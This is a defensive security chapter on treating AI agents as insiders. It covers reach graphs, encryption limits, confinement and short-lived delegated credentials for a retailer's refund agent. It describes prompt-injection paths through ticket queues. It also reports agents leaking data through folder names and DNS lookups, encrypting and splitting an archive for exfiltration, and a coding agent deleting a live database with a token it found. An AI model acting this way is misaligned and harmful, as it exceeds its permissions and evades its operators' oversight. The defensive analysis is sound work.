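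Podala Narasimha avoids the question by assuming, much as David C does, that a successful injection gives the attacker control of the agent, and that each safeguard must still hold when this happens. This assumption is sensible when deciding what the refund agent may touch, because none of the four actors can use a permission the agent lacks. It helps less in deciding what to watch for or how to respond.

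### What carries over from human insiders

Companies have long guarded against dishonest and careless employees by limiting each person's access, requiring two people for a large payment, keeping records and closing accounts when somebody leaves. These basic precautions still apply when the insider is an AI agent. METR asks about means, motive and opportunity, as a detective would, and those questions work for software too.

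Motive is the part of the human insider model that applies least well to an AI agent. An investigator who suspects an employee can look for debts, a grudge or an offer from a competitor, but in the retailer's table only the intruder has a motive of that kind. An agent can handle 399 tickets correctly and then misuse its access because of one injected sentence in the 400th, so a good record is weak evidence about how it will handle the next ticket. The prospect of dismissal or prosecution doesn't deter it.

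Working hours are no longer a clue. Opening customer records at three in the morning is suspicious for a clerk but normal for the refund agent, which works through every night. GTG-1002's agents kept track of their progress in an operation across sessions lasting several days. At their peak they also made several requests a second, too fast for a colleague to notice and interrupt.

The retailer might also run many copies of its refund agent, perhaps 20 in a busy week. They all use the same model and instructions, so a message that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. A dishonest clerk who wanted even one accomplice would have to risk recruiting them.

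Some differences between an agent and an employee favour the defender. The retailer can test the agent on thousands of invented complaints before giving it any access, and can afterwards read its transcript and run the same ticket again. The retailer should interpret the results carefully, because the same input can produce different actions on different runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution more generally that governance designed for people doesn't always translate to agents.

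### Reach as a graph

Once the actors have been described, the next step is to work out what each could affect. A list of permissions gives only part of the answer, because it covers only the systems an identity can use directly.

A directed graph can show what an insider can reach, directly or indirectly. Its nodes are identities, systems and permissions, and an arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can affect the second. An identity's reach is the set of all nodes that someone can get to from it by following any number of arrows.

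The refund agent has arrows to the ticket queue, the refund service and the customer database, so it can reach three assets. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to maintain its software. This agent reads tickets that mention website faults and acts on their contents, using a deployment system that installs changes on the company's servers. One of those servers runs payroll, so the deployment system can alter the payroll database.

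The refund agent writes notes in the ticket queue, and the second agent acts on text from the queue. That creates a path from the ticket queue through the second agent and the deployment system to the payroll database. The refund agent can now reach six assets, although nobody has changed its permissions. Someone reviewing those permissions one at a time would still find three sensible entries. The second agent's list would look sensible too, since it has to read about website faults and install the fixes.

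The graph also shows where to intervene.

| Links in place | Refund agent's reach |
|---|---|
| No second agent | 3 assets |
| All links | 6 assets |
| All except deployment system to payroll database | 5 assets |
| All except second agent to deployment system | 4 assets |
| All except ticket queue to second agent | 3 assets |

Cutting the second agent's link to the deployment system defeats its purpose, because it can no longer install anything. Cutting the link from the ticket queue instead reduces the reach to three assets again and lets the second agent keep working, as long as its instructions come through a channel that neither the refund agent nor the customers can write to.

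The same graph can also start from customers, because anyone who can submit a ticket can write to the queue. If injection works on the second agent, a stranger can reach payroll without involving the refund agent. The retailer should therefore trace paths from every point where one of its four actors could enter, including the public web form.

### Composition and gatekeeping

Least privilege limits what an identity can access. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that this is not enough for agents because their permissions combine, and proposes a further rule, least autonomy, which also limits what an agent can bring about through others. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do itself, plus everything that other agents may do if it can influence them, directly or through a chain of agents.

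Composition means combining permissions that are harmless separately, as in the path to payroll. In Cline's case, the agent that sorted problem reports couldn't publish software, but it shared temporary storage with the job that built each night's release, and that job had the publishing credentials. Whoever controlled the agent could affect the release job through that storage.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that agents on Now Assist, a platform sold by the business software company ServiceNow, could discover and recruit one another. Text planted where one agent would read it could therefore lead a more powerful agent to copy or change company data. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, the security firm that found the problem, said it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". No attacker was known to have used it, and MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk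 research rather than as an incident.

Gatekeeping is harder to spot. A gatekeeping agent cannot access a resource itself but can approve or enable access for another agent. Parisel describes two ways this goes wrong. In one, the agent that grants approval can also influence the agent that receives it, so whoever controls the approver can both grant access and direct how it is used. In the other, the agent asking for approval can influence the agent that decides.

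The second pattern is easy to build by accident. Suppose the retailer requires a checking agent to approve every large refund, based on the refund agent's case notes. The refund agent cannot approve anything, but it writes all the evidence the checking agent uses, so a customer's message that misleads the refund agent may also mislead the checking agent.

Parisel calls such arrangements collusion, an unfortunate name for a test that looks only at permissions and needs no intent from anyone.

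### Measuring how far a path goes

Not every arrow deserves the same attention. Parisel scores the distance between two actions by where their resources sit in the company's organisational tree:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and increases with the sensitivity of the more sensitive resource.

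Suppose the ticket queue and the refund service both belong to customer service, a department at depth 2, and F is 1.75. The distance between them is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. The deployment system belongs to another division, so the smallest unit containing both it and the refund service is the whole company. The distance between those two is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875, sixteen times as large.

Parisel's graph has only agents as nodes. An arrow runs from one agent to another if two conditions hold. First, one must write something the other reads, or the two must be able to exchange messages. Second, the greatest distance between their relevant actions must reach a threshold that the company sets. When agents share a resource, the relevant actions are what the first agent can write and what the second can read. When they exchange messages, all their actions count, and Parisel assumes influence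 in both directions because a reply can carry an injection just as a request can.

A worked example in the paper has ten agents, a threshold of 0.21875, and a separate limit of 0.5 on the distance that any one agent's effective autonomy may span. The two pairs of agents with a gatekeeping problem span only 0.21875, so a rule about how much authority each agent may hold would have passed all four. The method flags them because of the approval between them.

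For the retailer, the scores have two serious gaps, both of which Parisel acknowledges. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so looking up one customer and deleting the whole database count as equally close. The sensitivity labels also cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss, which is the most likely damage from an agent that pays refunds. In addition, the paper has no measurements from a real company and leaves calibration to future work. Most organisations would get more from the plain graph, with a rough estimate of the loss written beside each asset.

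### The six agencies' five categories of risk

A map of what an agent can reach mostly covers permissions, but other things can go wrong. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance that sorts the risks of agents into five categories. It wrote the guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

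| Category | What it covers | An example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone takes over its identity | The refund agent can read 200,000 customer records, though each ticket concerns one customer |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | Both agents work from one ticket queue with nothing separating them |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways nobody intended, or someone manipulates it | The refund agent pays a claim because the message tells it to |
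| Structural | Faults spread through connected agents, tools and outside components | A false note in a ticket leads the second agent to break payroll |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace a result to its cause | The payroll log names the deployment system's account and says nothing of the ticket |

The categories overlap, as the agencies' scenarios show. One scenario combines failures of privilege, structure and accountability. In it, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted identity.

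In another, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall's logs. The agent has permission to write almost anywhere, so it deletes the logs. Podala Narasimha lists this kind of insider among the possible adversaries, describing a user with few privileges who is allowed to make requests of the agent and uses it to exceed those privileges. The retailer's map should therefore include its staff as well as its customers.

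The graph represents privilege and structure well. It can show that a path to payroll exists, but not how likely the refund agent is to follow it or whether anyone could later reconstruct what happened.

### What the map leaves out

A map like this can produce too many warnings, because Parisel's method deliberately draws an arrow wherever one thing could affect another, even if it may never do so. Older attack graphs, which security researchers developed around 2002, include a step only where a specific flaw or configuration makes it possible. They raise fewer false alarms but need far more detail. The retailer's staff will stop using the map if it shows everything connected to everything.

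A map can also miss paths, which is more dangerous. It can't show unknown software flaws. No review of permissions would have revealed the flaws in OpenAI's package server, for example. A map can also leave out forgotten credentials. A map of what PocketOS had assigned to its coding agent might have ended at the staging environment, because the token that opened the live database had nothing to do with the task. At Cline, the missing path came from a GitHub default that lets every automated job in a repository use the shared storage, even if the job's author never asked for it.

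Even a correct map goes out of date. Parisel's model doesn't include time, so it can't represent a permission that still works for an hour after someone withdraws it. Parisel recommends recalculating whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change. Keeping the inputs accurate takes more work than the calculation itself, which needs at most about 3.9 million comparisons for 50 agents with 40 permitted actions each.

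In February, after Khan's disclosure, Cline's staff tried to replace the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one working. They checked the management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the live one. Eight days later, somebody used the exposed token. Cline now tests credentials directly to confirm that they no longer work.

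## What perimeter controls and encryption still stop

The service that received Cline's publishing token accepted it because it was genuine. Most security controls similarly check for the right network connection, password or key. They keep out people who lack these, but the refund agent has all three. The controls are still worth having because they greatly reduce the number of people who can attack the retailer.

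### The perimeter

A firewall checks each connection against rules about which machines may contact which others. The retailer's firewall stops a stranger on the internet from connecting directly to the customer database. It lets the refund agent through because a rule permits that connection. It also has to admit traffic to the web form for customer complaints, where an injected instruction arrives as ordinary text in an ordinary request.

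A remote-access gateway, such as a VPN server, admits staff who work outside the office and stops anyone without a staff credential. Hugging Face's gateway let in agents with stolen VPN credentials. Gateways are also exposed to the internet, so attackers can attack the devices directly. The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Enterprise Firewalls and VPNs, Exposing Over 70,000 Credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that did this and set up lasting access.

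A second factor at login stops a thief who has only a password. It would probably have kept Google's Gemini out of the company whose password it guessed. For the usual six-digit code, the phone and the login server each combine the current time with a shared secret number, called a seed. The server is therefore a target too. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Hacker Breaches Apereo CAS Servers, Steals About 9,000 MFA Secrets* (2026), an attacker using AI took about 9,000 seeds from the login servers of three organisations. Anyone with a seed can calculate the codes, so changing the password doesn't restore the second factor.

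The second factor is also checked only at login. Afterwards, the user's software sends a session token with each request. *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that infostealers, malware that collects credentials from infected computers, have collected such tokens for AI services. An attacker with a stolen token that still works doesn't need to log in. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google has seen attackers use AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours.

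The refund agent has no phone to receive a login code, and it runs at night, when nobody is there to enter one. It usually authenticates with a token alone, so the second factor on staff accounts doesn't protect it.

### Five kinds of encryption

Encryption turns readable data, or plaintext, into ciphertext that is useless without a key. The kinds differ in where the data becomes readable again.

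Encryption in transit stops eavesdroppers from reading data sent between two machines, and its certificates stop an impostor from posing as a retailer's server. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which sets the rules for businesses that handle card payments, requires this encryption whenever card numbers cross an open, public network. The standard only recommends it on a company's internal network. A retailer can therefore comply in full and still send readable card numbers across its own network, where an intruder may be listening.

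Disk encryption protects a lost or stolen drive. It typically uses one key for the whole disk and decrypts everything automatically while the system runs. According to the payment card security standard PCI DSS, as reproduced on the unofficial site WithPCI, this gives "no protection from a malicious individual" who has already got into a valid user account. Since 31 March 2025, the standard has not accepted disk encryption as the only protection for card numbers stored on a server's fixed drives.

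Database encryption can cover the whole database or only certain columns. Encrypting the whole database stops someone who copies its files or a backup from reading the data. It does little against an account with permission to run queries, because the database software decrypts the data before returning it.

End-to-end encryption protects a message from the servers that relay it, since only the recipient's device can decrypt it. If the retailer's chat system used it, the company running the chat servers could not read the complaints, but the refund agent could, because it would be the recipient. Filters on those servers could not detect an injected instruction either.

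Confidential computing keeps a program's data encrypted in memory, so the cloud provider's administrators and other programs on the same machine cannot read it. The processor can also sign a statement of which code it has loaded, which lets the retailer check that the genuine refund agent is running. That agent may still follow an instruction in a customer's email.

All five have the same limit. Encryption protects data from parties without the key, but a process that works on the data has to receive plaintext. If someone misleads an authorised process, it still receives the plaintext.

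### One record, from the disk to the model

The record of the customer with the cracked kettle passes through several of these layers in a few seconds.

1. On the disk the record is ciphertext twice over, because the retailer encrypts both the drive and the database.
2. The refund agent's lookup tool sends a query with the agent's token. The database confirms that the agent may read customer records.
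3. The operating system decrypts the relevant part of the disk, and the database software decrypts the record.
4. The record travels to the agent's server over an encrypted connection, which ends there. The code around the model now holds the plaintext.
5. That code adds the record to the model's context, the text the model works from at each step. If the retailer rents the model, the context crosses a second encrypted connection, and the AI company's servers decrypt it.

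The customer's name, address and order history are now in the same sequence of text as the customer's email. If the email contains an injected instruction to include other people's details in the reply, the agent can look them up the same way, even though every layer of encryption has worked correctly.

### Lampson's confinement problem

At this point, a program that holds a secret has to send it to someone outside the network. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) analysed a similar situation, in which a borrowed program on a shared computer might pass confidential data to the program's owner. A leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a malfunction, which shows up in wrong results.

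Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, now or later. The refund agent's case notes are one.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for using it, since the amount could encode information. The refund agent's equivalent is its reply to the customer.
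- Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how heavily a program loads the computer. The time the refund agent takes to answer could serve as one.

Lampson wrote that the main difficulty with storage is identifying every kind the system provides. OpenAI ran into this in July, when its agents began leaving messages in folder names. SANS Internet Storm Center describes another overlooked channel. ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked ordinary web requests but allowed the lookups that translate website names into addresses, and researchers at the security company Check Point showed that these could carry user data out. OpenAI deployed a fix in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

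Lampson thought the problem could be solved. A program that keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program cannot leak, but he called this total isolation "quite impractical". A looser rule allows a program to call others if each one is either trustworthy or also confined. OpenAI's package server was neither trustworthy nor confined, so it broke this rule. The person running the program must also determine everything that goes into its legitimate and covert channels. This can work for a bill, because the customer can calculate it in advance from published prices.

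This defense cannot work for a refund agent that writes its own replies. The retailer would have to decide the wording and timing of every reply without letting the record influence either, which would leave the agent with nothing to do. Once a model has read a secret, the words it chooses can depend on that secret, and a recipient who knows what to look for can learn something about the secret from them. A filter can catch a card number written in digits, but the same information can be expressed in countless other ways.

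Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the amount. Suppose the retailer lets the agent choose only among 16 standard replies. Each choice can carry at most 4 bits, since 2⁴ is 16. A random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so leaking one through the choice of reply would take at least 14 replies. A single free-form email could carry the whole number. Most retailers will want free-form emails, though, and will find it easier to limit what the agent reads.

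### Dividing the data with keys

Encryption can help with this if it divides the data into smaller parts than the agent's network access does.

The simplest division is a separate key for each data set. An intruder with the refund agent's token might obtain a payroll backup but could not decrypt it. An intruder could still reach payroll data through the second agent, because that agent can change the payroll software, which has to be able to decrypt its own data.

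The keys also need to be stored away from the data. The signing key that agents at OpenAI found on 19 July was encrypted, but OpenAI reports that the material for decrypting it was on the same server.

Field-level encryption protects sensitive fields with their own keys. A refund agent, for example, needs to know who bought a kettle and what it cost, but not the card number, so its lookup can return that field as ciphertext or just the last few digits.

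Tokenisation replaces the card number with a payment token, which is unrelated to login tokens. The refund agent passes the payment token to the refund service, and a separate payment system matches it to the real card. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* recommend considering payment tokens or single-use card numbers for AI systems that handle payments, with limits on how much each can spend, how often, where and for how long. They also advise companies to treat an AI system as a potential "malicious insider" in threat analysis. Payment tokens keep card numbers out of the agent's emails, but they don't stop the agent from granting a refund that isn't owed.

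The retailer can require two people for the most damaging operations, such as exporting the whole customer database. The card standard applies this idea to keys that staff handle by hand. Dual control means at least two people must authenticate before anyone uses the key. With split knowledge, each person holds a component that reveals nothing about the whole key. Cutting a key in half isn't split knowledge, because each half reveals part of the key.

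A method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir does qualify. Suppose the secret is 7. The system picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. Three custodians receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can work out the line and find its height at x = 0, which is 7. One custodian knows only a single point, and a line through that point could have any height at x = 0. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret. The PCI Security Standards Council adds that a custodian who once held one component must never receive a different one later, because that person would then know two.

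Under the council's AI principles, an AI system should not be a key custodian. Two copies of the refund agent would also be a poor substitute for two people, since the same message could mislead both copies.

### A limit of 50 records an hour

A key service is a separate system that holds encryption keys and never releases them. It can restrict the reading of encrypted data without involving a person each time. When a program sends it data to decrypt, the service checks the program's identity, then records and counts the request. It refuses the request if the count has reached a limit.

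At 400 tickets a day, the refund agent needs about 17 records an hour. The retailer sets the limit at 50 an hour, roughly three times the average, to allow for busy periods. Without a limit, an intruder reading five records a second could copy all 200,000 records in about 11 hours. At 50 an hour, copying them would take 4,000 hours, or more than five months.

These figures depend on four details of the design. Each record needs its own key, because a single key for the whole table would let the agent decrypt everything with one request. Other systems must not keep decrypted copies that the agent can read without asking the service. The limit must cover all instances of the agent together. If 20 instances each had an allowance of 50, they could read the database in 200 hours, a little over eight days. The service must also be able to identify requests from the refund agent. If every program's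 requests arrive under the database's own account, the service can't count the agent's separately.

Even a well-designed limit allows some theft. This one allows 1,200 records a day and the agent needs 400, so an intruder could take 800 a day without slowing the agent's normal work, starting with the most valuable customers. Someone could also use up the allowance by submitting many tickets, leaving real customers waiting.

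A rate limit works best for data whose value grows with the quantity stolen, so it protects credentials only weakly. In the five and a half hours after OpenAI's alert of 19 July, its agents read 956 secrets. A limit of 50 an hour would have cut that to 275 at most, but a single administrator's credential among them could have been enough to continue the attack.

### What encryption hides from the defender

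Encryption also makes the network harder to watch. Rose and colleagues expect that network analysis tools will be unable to read some, and possibly most, of a company's traffic. The tools can still record metadata, such as which machines are communicating, and machine learning can use it to pick out suspicious connections.

Recent improvements in encryption have made it harder for companies to inspect their own traffic. With older versions of TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting connections, a company could often give its monitoring equipment a copy of the server's long-term key and decrypt the traffic later. TLS 1.3 creates fresh keys for every session, so the long-term key is no longer enough. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* acknowledges that this can disrupt monitoring inside companies' own data centres. The project's practice guide (Newhouse,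 2025) covers ways of restoring it. With "break and inspect", a device in the middle decrypts the traffic, examines it and encrypts it again. With passive decryption, the monitoring system receives the keys and reads a copy of the traffic.

Both methods create another place that holds plaintext or keys, and an intruder will look for it. Rose and colleagues warn that stored traffic and metadata become targets. An insider can also encrypt data before sending it, so decrypting the connection reveals only more ciphertext. OpenAI says the agents inside Hugging Face encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset.

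Defenders therefore have to do more of their monitoring where the data is readable, on the machines at each end of a connection and in the services that handle requests. A network monitor would record only that the refund agent had contacted the customer database, as it does all day. The database's log could show that the agent had opened 40 customers' records while working on one ticket.

### Which actors each control stops

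| Control | Stops | Doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Strangers connecting directly to internal systems | Anyone using a permitted connection, including the public web form |
| Remote-access gateway | Outsiders without a staff credential | An intruder with a stolen VPN credential, or an agent already inside |
| Second factor at login | An intruder who has only a password | An intruder with a session token, or an agent that logs in with a token alone |
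| Encryption in transit | Eavesdroppers and impostor servers | Whoever controls either end of the connection |
| Disk encryption | A thief with the drive | Anyone with a valid account on the running system |
| Whole-database encryption | Someone who copies the files or a backup | Any account that may run queries |
| End-to-end encryption | The operators of the servers in between | The recipient, including an agent |
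| Confidential computing | The cloud provider's administrators and other programs on the machine | The program it protects, if somebody misleads it |
| Field-level encryption and payment tokens | The refund agent, or an intruder using its token, from reading card numbers | The same actors from reading the rest of the record or paying false claims |
| Two-person approval | One insider acting alone | Two people who collude, or whom the same false story convinces |
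| Key service with a limit | The refund agent, or an intruder using its token, from copying the whole database quickly | The same actors from reading up to 50 records an hour |

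## Giving the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

The account the refund agent uses determines whether the key service can count the agent's requests. The retailer could let the agent use an employee's login, put it on an account that several programs share, or give it its own identity.

### Three ways to log in an agent

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. If a retailer's agent uses a customer service manager's token, every system treats it as the manager. When a refund goes out under her name, the log doesn't show whether she or the agent issued it. The retailer can't cut off the agent without locking her out too. The agent can also do everything she can, which is usually far more than its job requires.

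*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools. If its user lends it an older type of personal token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

A service account belongs to software instead of a person, and companies often let several programs share one. Logs can then trace an action only to the group of programs. Revoking the credential stops all of them, so staff hesitate to do it. The account also has to hold every permission that any of the programs needs. OpenAI's workloads shared a credential in this way.

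If the agent has its own identity, the retailer can identify its actions in the log and disable it without affecting other users. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a distinct identity for every agent. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, also wants each agent to have a human owner who approves what it may access. If the retailer runs 20 copies of the refund agent, each copy needs its own identity so that they don't end up sharing an account again.

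| | Attribution | Revocation | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The log names the employee | Locks out the employee too | Everything the employee can do |
| Shared service account | The log names a group of programs | Stops every program in the group | Everything any of them needs |
| Own identity | The log names the agent | Stops only the agent | Whatever the retailer grants it |

The last cell of the table depends on somebody trimming the permissions, and companies are bad at this. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Agents with excess permissions don't reliably limit themselves to the tools a task requires. In a test of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models picked a more powerful tool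 than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Even careful trimming can't narrow the refund agent's fixed permissions much, because any of 200,000 customers may write next and the permissions have to cover all of them.

### Hardy's compiler

Broad authority also makes the confused deputy problem more likely. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

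Tymshare had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were also stored there. Users could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

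Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sets of authority, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, and knowing the file's name would not help.

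For the refund agent, an order number works like the name of that file. A customer who learns a neighbour's order number can put it in a complaint. The refund service then checks the agent's permission, which covers every order.

Capabilities alone are less reliable with a language model than with a compiler. A compiler with two capabilities uses each where its programmers specified, but a model chooses between them based on everything it has read, including the customer's message. So it is safer to give the agent only the authority the current ticket requires.

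### Delegation in five steps

The retailer can arrange this if customers sign in before they complain. OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to somebody's account without the password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another.

The extension supports two arrangements. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, and the service receiving it can't tell that a program is involved. In delegation, the new token identifies both the user and the program acting for them. With the refund agent, delegation works like this:

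1. The customer signs in, and the retailer's login service issues the user's token. It identifies the customer, expires at a set time and can include a field stating that the refund agent may act for her.
2. The refund agent has a token of its own, which identifies it as the refund agent.
3. The code around the model sends both tokens to the issuer. It says which service it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
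4. The issuer checks that both tokens are valid, that the agent may act for this customer, and that the retailer's policy allows the request. It then signs a new token with the customer as the subject and the agent as the actor, good only for refunds at the refund service.
5. The refund service checks the signature, the expiry time, the permitted action and whether the token is meant for it. It looks up the order and refuses if the order belongs to someone else.

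The model may still follow the customer's injected instruction, but a request with the neighbour's order number now fails at the fifth step because it carries only that customer's rights.

The safe rule for the issuer is an intersection:

effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

| | Records | Orders | Address changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer may act on | Her own | Her own six | Her own |
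| The agent may act on | All 200,000 | All | None |
| The ticket needs | Hers | One | None |
| The token allows | Hers | One | None |

Ordinary code has to fill in the third row, for example from the order the customer selected on the form. If the model decided what the task needs, an injected sentence could widen the task's access.

This is easy for refunds but hard for general-purpose agents. A coding assistant that summarises problem reports today may have to fix the software tomorrow, which requires permission to change it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, but leaves the question open.

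Token exchange doesn't enforce the intersection. Jones and colleagues define the messages and leave the policy to whoever runs the issuer, so a badly configured issuer can follow the standard and still grant too much access. The agent's token is also optional, and without it the exchange can only produce impersonation. A request for several actions at several services covers every combination, so an agent that asks for "read" and "refund" at both the customer database and the refund service is requesting four permissions when it needs two. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

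If a customer emails without signing in, the agent gets no user token. The retailer can send her a link to sign in, or let the agent answer general questions without opening any records. Even if she signs in, a token can't confirm her claim that the kettle was cracked.

### Proving which program is asking

The second step assumes that the agent can prove its identity. If it does so with a password stored in a settings file, anyone who can read the file can pose as the agent.

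With workload identity, the agent doesn't need a stored password. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) defines how to issue such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When a program requests an identity, a SPIRE process on the same machine checks properties such as the system account the program runs under and the software image it started from. If these match what the retailer registered, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token, which SPIRE replaces before it expires. The check covers the program and where it runs, so an agent following an injected instruction still passes.

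Tokens need protection too, because most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A bound token contains a fingerprint of a cryptographic key. The agent's code signs each request with that key, and the service compares the signature with the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token out of a log can't use it, because they don't have the key to sign requests. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) lists one standard for bound tokens, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, among the building blocks for agents.

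Binding tokens to a key would disrupt much of the trade in tokens stolen by infostealers, provided the key stays in hardware or in a separate process that the malware can't read. It doesn't stop an intruder who controls the agent's machine from using the key there to sign new requests.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

A credential broker is a separate service that holds passwords and keys so that they never enter the model's context. The model therefore can't repeat them in an email. To refund an order, for example, the agent sends the broker a request. The broker checks the request, adds the credential, forwards it to the refund service and returns only the result.

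If PocketOS had kept all its tokens in a broker, its coding agent would not have found the token it used to delete the live database. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposes going further by running the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged "runner" in separate containers.

Secrets can still get into the context by other routes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets tools ask the user for information during a task. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* points out that this can bring passwords into the conversation, although the protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive material.

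A broker can also become a confused deputy. If it forwards whatever the agent asks for, an attacker who injects instructions into the agent can make full use of a secret that the model has never seen. The broker therefore needs rules for individual actions. It also needs strong protection because it holds everyone's credentials.

### Tokens that can only shrink

The retailer may want to pass part of the agent's authority to a helper program without asking the issuer each time. Macaroons, credentials that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, allow this because whoever holds one can add restrictions to it but can't remove any.

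They rely on a keyed fingerprint function, HMAC, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose the refund service holds a secret key K and issues a macaroon with a serial number. The agent's code then adds two restrictions:

s₀ = HMAC(K, serial number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order 88213 only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 14:05")

The helper receives the serial number, the two restrictions and s₂. When it presents them, the refund service starts from K, repeats the three calculations and checks that the result is s₂. To drop the time limit, the helper would have to present s₁, which it never received and can't work out from s₂.

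The agent's code still has s₀, so adding restrictions limits only the helper. To limit the agent, the ticket system should add restrictions to the macaroon before the agent gets it. Macaroons are normally bearer tokens, so a stolen copy works until one of its restrictions blocks its use.

### How long a token should last

Many tokens are self-contained, so the refund service can check the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. A token valid for 60 minutes can stay in use for up to 60 minutes after it is revoked, and one valid for 5 minutes for up to 5. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's lifetime, the average is half of that.

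Suppose one copy of the refund agent runs around the clock, using one token at a time, and an intruder with the token reads five customer records a second.

| Token | Longest use after revocation | Requests to the issuer per day | Records an intruder could read in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid for 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 24 | 18,000 |
| Valid for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 | 1,500 |
| Checked with the issuer at every tool call | None | About 4,000 | None |

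The last column assumes there is no key service. With the limit of 50 records an hour, the intruder gets 50 records in either of the first two cases, because it takes only ten seconds to use up the allowance. A short credential lifetime adds little where a good rate limit exists, and matters more for actions without one.

Shorter token lifetimes make an agent more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer fails for 20 minutes, an agent that renews its 5-minute token only on expiry will stop. With a 60-minute token, it has a one in three chance of stopping. Renewing halfway through the token's lifetime would always keep an agent with a 60-minute token running through the outage, but an agent with a 5-minute token would still stop.

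For the refund agent, 5 minutes is probably better. Most tickets need only a few calls, and a 20-minute wait for a refund does little harm. Jones and colleagues give an example of a token that lasts only 60 seconds, for a single call to another service.

Expiry protects the retailer even when nobody notices a theft or the staff make a mistake. Cline's exposed publishing token still worked eight days after the staff thought they had deleted it, and a token with a one-hour lifetime would have been useless by then. But a short lifetime doesn't stop an intruder who can renew the token, so the renewal process needs at least as much protection as the tokens, as the token-renewal flaw in OpenAI's package server showed. Expiry also can't prevent damage that happens faster than any practical token lifetime, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

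When a token expires, the data the agent fetched with it, such as a customer's address, stays in the model's context. Parkinson and colleagues address this in a proposal they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and leases others for a limited time, and each lease uses up part of a budget. If the agent has read sensitive data, the issuer keeps treating the session as sensitive until somebody discards its context. They have not yet tested how well this works.

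### The standards in late 2026

In February, NIST published a concept paper in which Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The candidate standards included OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. The project would cover only agents inside companies, leaving outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, said that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing.

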